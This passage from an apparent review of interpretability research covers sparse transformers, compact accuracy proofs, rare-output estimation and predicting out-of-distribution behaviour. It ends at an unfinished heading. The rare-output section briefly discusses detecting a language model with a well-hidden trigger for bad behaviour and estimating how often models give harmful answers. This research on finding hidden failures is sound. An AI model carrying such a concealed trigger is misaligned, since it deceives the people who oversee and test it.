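Researchers can also train a model that is easier to read, so that they don't need an imperfect imitation of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then cut each model down to the parts needed for simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were often small enough to understand connection by connection.

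A model with sparser weights is less capable at a given size. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them up while keeping their circuits readable. The method therefore can't yet produce a readable model that competes with leading language models. A sparse model's circuits also don't necessarily describe how a conventional model does the same task.

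Researchers still need to test a circuit on new prompts, even if the model was trained to be sparse. Gao and colleagues chose a set of prompts for each task and removed the parts of the model that those prompts didn't require. The resulting circuit might therefore not cover the same task in different words, a problem that Wu and colleagues found in conventional models.

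## Can a simplified account guarantee how often a network is right?

Most of the checks described so far used a sample of inputs, so a circuit or replacement model that passed them could still fail on an untested input. For a very small network, researchers can prove that its accuracy over an entire set of inputs is at least some value. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. If each position can hold any of 64 symbols, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs with four positions, more than a billion with five, and more than 10³⁶ with 20.

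*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an account of how a network works could shorten a proof of how often the network is right.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block. On average, they were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

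The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers: raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has little effect. Given 12, 50, 31 and 20, the head attends almost entirely to 50 and outputs 50.

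Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result can't be higher than the true accuracy. The argument holds for any weights, so the guarantee is valid even if the simplified account is inaccurate, although the guaranteed accuracy will then be low.

Where their account leaves part of the network unexplained, Gross and colleagues assume that part takes the values that would most reduce the network's accuracy. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, replaced the heads outside their circuit with average outputs.

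### Shorter proofs and lower guarantees

The first shortcut reduces the number of sequences to check. Suppose a sequence of four numbers has 50 as its largest, 20 as its last, and 12 and 31 as the other two. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right on this sequence if it is right on every version that uses only one of 12 and 31, so they only have to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of symbols, whereas the exponent for running every input rises with each extra position. This proof takes about four million times fewer arithmetic operations than running every input.

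A further shortcut makes more use of the simplified account. Attention falls off so steeply that numbers well below the largest have little influence, so the researchers treat them as a group and assume the most harmful case. They choose a minimum gap, typically between one and five, and count the network as wrong on any sequence where another number is closer than that to the largest. For the network they studied most closely, this meant counting about 6.9 per cent of sequences as wrong for this reason alone.

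They tried 102 proof strategies: the full run, the check on three different numbers, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. The table shows the average guarantee over the 151 networks for four of these strategies.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
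| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last step more than halves the guarantee and saves almost nothing at this size. It would save more with a larger vocabulary.

The shortcuts are most useful for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. They estimate that running every possible 20-number sequence through a network would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that checks up to three different numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent, while the networks' actual accuracy was about 99.5 per cent.

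Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that matched the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test explanations in general. These proofs cover every input, whereas an ordinary faithfulness score covers only a sample.

But a guarantee can be low even when the account is good, because the mathematics may be too crude. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. The two parts always cancel out, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −63, gives −63. Gross and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the shared part from one term to the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent guarantee in the table would have been 34.9 per cent for the same networks and the same account.

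The guarantee also depends on how common each input is. Gross and colleagues counted all sequences equally, so a guarantee of 95.31 per cent allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. The head copies numbers below about 7 less reliably. Sequences containing only such numbers are only about 0.01 per cent of the total, so a network could fail on all of them without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Someone who used the network only on small numbers would learn nothing from the guarantee. The guarantee still limits the error rate when the mix of inputs changes less drastically. If no sequence becomes more than twice as common, the error rate can't exceed 9.38 per cent, twice the original limit.

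### How small errors compound

The lowest guarantee in the table, 31.6 per cent, comes from how Gross and colleagues handle the part of the attention scores that the account doesn't explain. The scores are the product of four matrices, and the researchers keep the strongest patterns in each matrix and treat the rest as error. In the network they studied most closely, multiplying out the four leftover matrices shows that the error changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so this error shouldn't put a smaller number ahead of a larger one.

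But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. If the researchers multiply only some of them, they can prove a limit of 5.67, which is still less than one step. If they multiply none and bound the error one matrix at a time, the limit is 97.06, enough to reverse the order of two numbers about 14 apart. An even cruder method, which multiplies together a measure of each matrix's overall size, gives 2,732, about six times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63.

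In two proofs that were otherwise alike, raising the limit from 5.67 to 97.06 cut this network's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5 to 29.3 per cent.

The limits grow because each matrix's worst case may require a different input. Suppose one matrix doubles the first number in a vector and the next doubles the second. Together they double the vector's length, but multiplying their separate worst cases gives a factor of four. After ten such pairs, the true factor is 1,024 and the worst-case limit is over a million. Deep networks multiply many more matrices than this one, so the problem is likely to get worse with size.

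Gross and colleagues also filled the leftover matrices with random numbers of similar size, and the largest error was then about 1.31. The real value of 1.85 is higher, which suggests that the leftovers contain some structure that the account does not include, but it is far closer to 1.31 than to 97. Treating the leftovers as random would therefore have given a fairly good estimate of the error, though it would have been slightly too low and would not have proved a limit. The researchers suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with arguments about what typically happens.

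### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Random testing would give a tighter estimate of average accuracy than these proofs, although without certainty. If a network makes no errors in even a few hundred random tests, its error rate is unlikely to be above one or two per cent. Testing is much less useful for an output that appears once in a million inputs. Such an output could still matter if a model has many users, or if someone deliberately looks for the inputs that cause it.

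In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating such probabilities in transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a model would give a particular token the highest score on each of eight kinds of random input, such as jumbled Python code. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. In that many runs, a token with a probability of one in a million has only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing even once. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input.

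One of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's internal vectors:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vector just before the final matrix each time.
2. Find a direction in which a relatively small change would make the model output the target token.
3. Split each vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated across the runs.
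4. Combine the first part from every run with the remainder from every run, and calculate the share of these n² artificial vectors that would produce the token.

For example, suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual in a certain way, and each is unusual on one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the token appears on one input in a million. In 10,000 runs, we would probably never see it, but we would expect about ten runs with an unusual first part and ten with an unusual remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives 100 million artificial vectors, of which about 100 would produce the token, or one in a million.

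The estimate's weakness is its assumption of independence. Two uncorrelated quantities can still reach their extremes together, which would make the estimate too low, or never do so, which would make it too high.

The main alternative, importance sampling, favours input tokens that raise the target's score, so that the target appears more often, and then corrects for the change. For example, an input that has become 1,000 times as common counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton found that their two versions of importance sampling did best, followed by the decomposition. Both approaches beat the best constant guess, which Wu and Hilton used to represent ordinary sampling because ordinary sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

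For this ranking, Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Because an estimate of zero would have an infinite score, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs but a score that can handle zeros without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition tended to overestimate. They also introduced a method that moves through the space of internal vectors in stages, each closer to producing the target, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. This method was usually more accurate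 than the decomposition when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. The decomposition's tendency to overestimate made it the better method when the score penalized underestimates heavily.

Wu and Hilton argue that methods that use internal vectors are still worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes the cryptographic function SHA-256. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can easily estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. A language model with a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour might present a similar problem.

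### Scaling up by 2026

Neither approach has been applied to anything close to a commercial language model. Gross and colleagues' networks had no feed-forward blocks or layer normalisation, and the next network they planned to study was a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Gross said that he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling the proofs up, but he described a practical one. Proving with little computation that many randomly chosen directions barely overlap seems to require solving open problems in computer science. Researchers might have to rearrange a network so that its parts fit together systematically.

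Another option is to prove narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns claims about a circuit, such as that a particular connection is necessary, into statements that an automated solver can check. These claims cover a finite set of inputs and a limited set of candidate outputs, so they guarantee nothing about other prompts.

Parulekar and Liu's experiments still used models with at most four layers, and every target was a single token. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, have since moved to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a feed-forward network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution, including its averages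 and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

But these networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. Training creates structure that random weights lack, such as a head that attends to the largest number. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, conjectures more generally that if sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, but this remains a goal.

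Researchers have made more progress on large models with methods that mostly rely on running them. Parulekar and Liu describe one by Angell and colleagues that alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change as in importance sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged, generate many partial answers and repeatedly shift computing time towards those that seem most likely to end in the rare failure. This gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on both small and modern large models, without using any account of how the models work.

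## Can activity on familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

To prove or estimate an error rate, researchers have to specify the inputs in advance. For unfamiliar inputs they often can't, so two groups have tried to work from what a network does internally on familiar ones. Li and colleagues used small networks that could fit their training labels either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting, and tried to predict which rule each network would apply to new strings. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a language model with eight billion parameters would make mistakes. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who rewrote transformers as RASP-like programs.)

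### Three rules in 270 networks

Li and colleagues trained the 270 bracket networks using 18 combinations of settings, with 15 different seeds for each. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. All of them labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly.

The researchers then gave each network 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were badly nested. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that checked nesting would score 100 per cent and one that only counted brackets would score 0. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0. Another 18 scored about 55 per cent because they accepted any string that started with an opening bracket and rejected the rest.

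These 18 networks can't have relied on the first bracket for familiar strings, or they would have mislabelled half of the strings they were supposed to reject. All of them had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seem to have passed through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues suspect that a crude mechanism from early training remained in the 18 networks, with no visible effect until they were given unfamiliar strings.

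Only 28 networks reached 90 per cent on the nesting rule, and only three reached 100. The results only partly support Li and colleagues' description of rule-following as all-or-nothing. Scores varied widely among three-layer networks, and just 53 per cent of all the networks finished with scores of at most 20 per cent or at least 80 per cent. Changing the random seed for either the starting weights or the data order, with the other settings fixed, could shift a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

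### Heads that track the nesting

Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket. Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket from that marker. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In `())(((`, the running differences are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on this string if it gives the third bracket more attention than every other bracket, or less than every other bracket. They called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both violations and non-violations.

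Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads attend more to the violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends on a violation. A sign-matching head would therefore attend more to the violations in `())())`, which ends with a difference of −2, but more to the other brackets in `())(((`, which ends with a difference of 2. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent both.

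A network that only counts brackets has no obvious use for such a pattern. Li and colleagues therefore predicted that a network with a hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. One-layer networks, which never learned the nesting rule, had no hierarchical heads. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, perhaps because a network can also check nesting by spreading its attention almost evenly.

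Some of the networks were easy to predict. For example, all the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, so their settings were enough to predict their behaviour. To see what the heads add, Li and colleagues compared three predictors on networks they had set aside. Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

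| Predictor | New networks, settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available for comparison, the settings alone were the best predictor. For a new combination of settings, they were almost useless, but the two predictors that used internal activity still did better than chance. Large language models are probably closer to the second case, because few developers could afford to train dozens of copies of one. In both cases, the attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, even though the heads are easier to interpret.

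### Removing the heads

If a hierarchical head carries out the nesting check, removing its attention pattern should make the network worse at the check. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a network spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads got worse, but networks with sign-matching heads got better, rejecting more of the badly nested strings. The results were the same when they did this to one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average. The presence of a sign-matching head predicted that a network followed the nesting rule, but the head also seemed to interfere with the rule.

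The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because Li and colleagues classified the heads differently in the two experiments. They used attention on familiar strings to predict the rules, but attention on unfamiliar strings to show that ablation can help. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25 per cent switched to consistently favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers kept the classification from familiar strings, which is the one a forecaster would have had, ablation tended to lower accuracy on unfamiliar strings for both types of head, as one would expect.

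In the experiment, flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but often changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings considerably. As mentioned earlier, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere. If so, an ablation that does no damage on familiar inputs is only weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

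It isn't clear why a head would appear alongside a rule that it hinders. Sign-matching heads are more common in networks trained with weight decay, so, unlike the first-bracket mechanism, they probably aren't left over from early training. Li and colleagues speculate that the heads could be a by-product of learning to check nesting, or that they could malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

### Turning statements into questions

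A second experiment used 79 larger networks, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. They had the same architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds. They were trained on statements such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", where the first auxiliary verb ("does") is also the main one. A network could therefore learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main auxiliary to the front.

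The two rules turn the statement "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues used only familiar statements to measure where heads in the first three layers directed their attention just before the network wrote the question. In 59 of the 79 networks, at least one of these heads put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary.

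Based on the published percentages, about 45 of these 59 networks mostly used the main-auxiliary rule on new statements, as did about eight of the other 20. The head is therefore informative, but less so than the 45 out of 59 suggests, because about two-thirds of all 79 networks mostly used this rule. The head scored 0.76 on the scale used in the table above.

Ablating the heads changed how often the networks used the main-auxiliary rule by less than one percentage point on average, and had no effect on familiar statements. The heads predicted use of the rule without measurably helping or hindering it. The reversal seen in the bracket networks didn't recur here, so Li and colleagues call it an existence proof, not a general result.

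### Checking whether a model used its usual method

Huang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on tasks for which earlier researchers had proposed at least a partial algorithm. They reasoned that when the model answers familiar questions correctly by a certain method, its answer to an unfamiliar question is more likely to be right if it used the same method. They call their main test counterfactual simulation.

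One task asks whether a price falls within a range. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers yes if both are true. The test has four steps:

1. **Collect verified questions.** These are familiar questions that the model answers correctly. For example, it answers no to "Does the following item cost between $4.00 and $9.00? Item: $12.00."
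2. **Find where the model stores the result of each check.** A search procedure looks for directions in the residual stream that carry the result. If we exchange only this part of the vector between two verified questions, the answer should change as the algorithm implies. Huang and colleagues found both results at the token for the whole-dollar part of the price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower limit and layers 11 and 12 for the upper one.
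3. **Transplant a result from the test question.** Suppose the test question uses lira signs, with limits of ₤5.00 and ₤10.00 and a price of ₤7.00, and the model answers yes. The researchers run the model on the verified $12.00 question but insert the upper-limit result from the lira question. A price of $12.00 is already above the lower limit, so the answer should change from no to yes.
4. **Repeat with other verified questions, and for the other check.** The score is the share of cases where the expected answer follows. A low score suggests that the model didn't use its usual method and that its answer may be wrong.

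The transplant in step 3 is an interchange intervention on part of a vector:

new vector = (I − QᵀQ)·v + QᵀQ·t

Here v is the vector from the verified question, t is the vector from the test question, and the rows of Q are the directions found in step 2. The first term keeps everything about the verified question except the result of the check, so it still includes details such as dollar signs. The second term adds only the result from the test question. The researchers use many verified questions to average over these background details.

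Researchers can infer the expected result from the model's own answer to the test question, so they don't need an answer key. But a model might pass this test if it made a check incorrectly and then used the wrong result in the usual way. The method also requires running the model on the test question and on each verified question. As with de Varda and colleagues' measure of circuit use, researchers can therefore use it only to judge answers the model has already given.

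### Ten kinds of altered prompt

Besides price ranges, Huang and colleagues used four tasks: the indirect object task, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They altered the prompts for each task in two ways that left the task itself unchanged. They looked for alterations that lowered the model's accuracy, and the drops ranged from one percentage point for longer Harry Potter passages to 27 points for a reworded indirect object task.

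They compared counterfactual simulation with two main alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the words of its own answer. The other is a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate right from wrong answers, which usually reads the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and otherwise works like the scores for the bracket networks. The table covers seven of the ten settings. For confidence, it shows the best of four measures in each setting.

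| Altered prompt | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range with lira signs | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with the prompt in Japanese | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cities, with examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
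| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier baselines. Its advantage was largest where researchers understand the algorithm well, as in the tasks on prices and names. For the exam questions, they know how the model handles the multiple-choice format but not how it answers a question about algebra or international law. Confidence predicted slightly better on familiar exam questions (0.81 against 0.79). Researchers also only partly understand the mechanism behind the Harry Potter task, where confidence was clearly better for longer passages. Counterfactual simulation's small lead on the reworded version is within the variation between repeated runs.

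The probe shows that a signal can work well on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. It scored 0.96 on ordinary price questions, above counterfactual simulation's 0.91, but dropped to 0.63 when the questions used lira signs. On the reworded indirect object task, it scored 0.44, worse than guessing.

Counterfactual simulation differs from this probe in several ways, so its success doesn't prove that causal features are the reason. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe at the last token and at the causal location, where the model stores the results that the algorithm needs. The two places differ in six of the settings, and the probe did better at the causal location in all six, with an average of 0.81 against 0.70. On the reworded indirect object task, however, a probe that read only background information scored 0.75, compared with 0.67 at the causal location.

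A feature with a causal role isn't necessarily a good predictor either. When Huang and colleagues transplanted vectors in early layers, some strongly affected the answer but were weak predictors of whether it was right. The researchers think the model computes these vectors easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. In the price task, for instance, the model must read the price correctly to answer correctly, but knowing that it did so doesn't help us detect an error in a later comparison.

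Confidence became less useful as the prompts became more misleading. In the city task, each prompt began with two examples from the same country. When the examples were Vietnamese cities, the model was still 89 per cent accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. When they were cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell much further and confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

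A good score can still mean many false alarms, because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while the model actually answered 91 per cent of the lira questions correctly. Suppose a warning catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers and also flags 20 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 right ones, so most of the warnings would be mistaken. For price ranges, a short program could check the answers instead. The method would be more valuable for questions without an easy check, but researchers don't yet have a complete algorithm for many of them.

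### Comparing networks or comparing answers

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable predictors are features the model uses to produce its answers. Li and colleagues, however, successfully predicted behaviour from heads that don't always support it. These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues compared many networks, while Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single network.

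Suppose that 50 out of 100 networks follow the nesting rule, and that 40 of these have a certain type of head, but only two of the other 50 do. If a network has the head, we can predict that it follows the rule and expect to be right 40 times out of 42. This is true even if removing the head would improve all 40 networks. Training may just tend to produce the head and the rule together. But a network with the head has it for every input, so we can't use its presence to predict which strings the network will get wrong.

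To predict one model's errors, we need a feature that varies between inputs. Many such features will correlate with errors in a given set of prompts by coincidence. For example, if the harder questions happened to be longer, a probe might learn to detect length, and a new prompt template could remove the correlation between length and errors. An intermediate result that the model needs for its answer is more likely to keep predicting errors, although the model might still reach the right answer in another way.

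For predictors that compare networks, a new way of training the networks is the equivalent of a new template. The hierarchical heads became less reliable when the training changed, dropping from 0.85 to 0.73. Li and colleagues didn't test whether heads that support the nesting rule hold up better than heads that don't, so their results don't contradict the finding from Llama. Heads of both types, classified on unfamiliar strings, correlated about equally strongly with the rule.

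Counterfactual simulation assumes that the vectors found on familiar questions play the same role on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket networks, a quarter of the sign-matching heads changed their behaviour on new strings, and ablation had quite different effects. If Llama switched to a backup method that also worked, counterfactual simulation would wrongly flag its answer as suspect. The high scores suggest such switches were uncommon on the tasks with well-understood algorithms, but they don't show how common they are on other tasks.

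The two methods also need different information. Li and colleagues could predict a network's rule without running the network on any unfamiliar strings, but they needed many trained networks to establish that the heads were a useful sign. Huang and colleagues needed only one model but had to run it on every question whose answer they wanted to judge.

### Does a good account have to be true?

An older dispute in the philosophy of science underlies these methods. Realists think a successful theory describes things that really exist, such as electrons, while instrumentalists think it only needs to predict what we observe. The corresponding question for neural networks is whether an interpretation has to describe the mechanism correctly or only has to predict behaviour.

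Many interpretability researchers lean towards realism. *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, sets out the theory behind interchange interventions. It says that the fundamental aim of explainable AI is to explain why a model makes its predictions, and that for many purposes this means giving a causal explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations that lead from input to output. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and think interpretability researchers should try to extract it. They define an account as explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's internal activity at each layer, over a given distribution of inputs, and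 as behaviourally faithful if it only gives the same outputs. A short program that checks whether brackets are nested correctly could match a network trained on that task on every string, but it would not be explanatorily faithful if the network used different steps.

They compare a network treated as a black box to an oracle. We can trust its predictions because it has been right before, but nothing in a prediction's content gives us a reason to trust it. The same worry applies to the hierarchical heads. Li and colleagues can cite the heads' record in 180 networks, but they don't know why the heads accompany the nesting rule, so they can't predict when the two will stop occurring together.

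Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. They compare it to genetics, where researchers have found correlations between inherited traits, such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers, without first working out the mechanism. They also note that causal experiments can mislead, because editing one gene can disturb unrelated processes, and removing one part of a network might likewise disturb unrelated parts of its computation.

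Their position is less opposed to realism than this label suggests. They want to know which rule a network follows, and they check this against its answers to new strings. But they don't require the head they used as evidence to play any part in carrying out the rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept the prediction while denying that it explains the network.

One objection to realism is that several accounts may fit a network equally well, leaving it unclear which is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, but Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of logic-gate readings that fitted the activity of the same tiny circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rely on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise. They accept that the search for explanations would be hopeless without it.

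The more serious difficulty for predicting behaviour is that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the distribution of inputs. An account could match every step of a network's computation on familiar strings but be wrong about unfamiliar ones, for example if an attention head changes its role. A realist who wanted to use the account to predict behaviour on new inputs would need further reason to think the mechanism stays the same.

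Knowing the mechanism can suggest where to look for failures. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the characters "@@" would disrupt line breaking because they had seen what the counting heads attended to. A correlation across networks wouldn't have suggested that test. An account can predict behaviour without describing the mechanism correctly, but a correct one may make it easier to see which changes to the input matter.

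### Evidence from larger models

There is little evidence yet that either method works on models larger than those in the original experiments. The biggest bracket network had about 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to large models, where individual heads have less distinct roles and researchers don't know the possible rules in advance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the city task on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, using only familiar prompts. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 and confidence scored at most 0.65. The simulation's score fell to 0.61 when they used the probabilities of the first few tokens instead of checking whether the model named the expected country. They didn't try the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation it would need. Confidence scored up to 0.90 on that model, so the simulation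 would have had less room to improve on it.

De Varda and colleagues studied arithmetic in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their results give related but weaker support, because circuit use predicted correct answers no better than the model's uncertainty did in the one model where they compared the two.

Lee and colleagues think detecting failures of generalisation is still a significant challenge for interpretability. They suggest checking whether a model treats an input and a slightly transformed version of it the same way. Models with this property, called invariance, tend to generalise better. Researchers would have to choose suitable transformations, but they wouldn't need a full algorithm for the task.

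*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Anthropic, 2026) tested three interpretability tools by having an AI agent judge claims that a certain feature of a prompt caused a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three model families, even after the researchers tried to improve how the agents used the tools.

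The agent sometimes used the tools' output. In one case, a model made an error with a function that returns random numbers. A tool's output indicated that the model expected a whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent work out that misleading parameter names had caused the error. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled out the gains.

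## What does it mean to say that a model can do something, or tends to?

When people say that a model can add two-digit numbers, or that it tends to agree with its user, they expect this to hold for prompts nobody has tried. Philosophers have studied similar claims about ordinary objects. Fragility, for example, is a disposition, a property defined by what an object would do under certain conditions. A fragile glass may sit on a shelf for a century and never break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that objects can therefore differ in their dispositions because of behaviour that is merely possible. Two bracket networks could differ in this way because one would accept `())(` and the other would reject it, even if nobody ever gives them that string.

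### Finks, masks and capacities

On the simplest account of dispositions, the conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Carnap, Ryle and Quine among those who linked dispositions to conditionals in roughly this way.

C. B. Martin published the best-known objection in 1994, as Schrenk (2010) recounts in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*. Suppose a wire counts as live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. Martin imagined attaching a dead wire to an "electro-fink", a device that detects the touch and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, but until then the wire is dead. A reverse device would cut the power to a live wire at the moment of contact. In both cases the test changes the property it is supposed to reveal, so the conditional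 gives the wrong answer.

A mask blocks a property's effect without changing the property. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone struck it. *Teleological Dispositions* credits the term "mask" to Johnston and a similar example to Bird, in which a poison is still disposed to kill even if the person who swallows it also takes the antidote.

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis repaired the analysis by referring to the object's internal properties. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property that, together with a blow, would make it break if it were struck and kept that property for long enough. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* accepts that this solves the problem of finks, which add or remove the property. It doesn't solve the problem of masks, because the foam leaves the structure of the glass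 unchanged.

Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* discusses defenses by Choi and Gundersen. Choi holds that a conditional of the right kind already excludes finks and masks. One could also try to exclude them by adding "in ordinary conditions" to the conditional. Most people would agree on what ordinary conditions are for a glass, but for a language model they depend on the prompt, the sampling method and much else.

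The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright uses the word "capacity" for a looser connection between a property and an outcome. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, but whether a particular headache goes away also depends on everything else that affects it. One could describe attention heads in the same way, though the comparison isn't Cartwright's. In the indirect object circuit, a name mover head raises the score for "Mary" while a negative name mover lowers it, so neither head determines the output alone.

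### Testing whether a model can add

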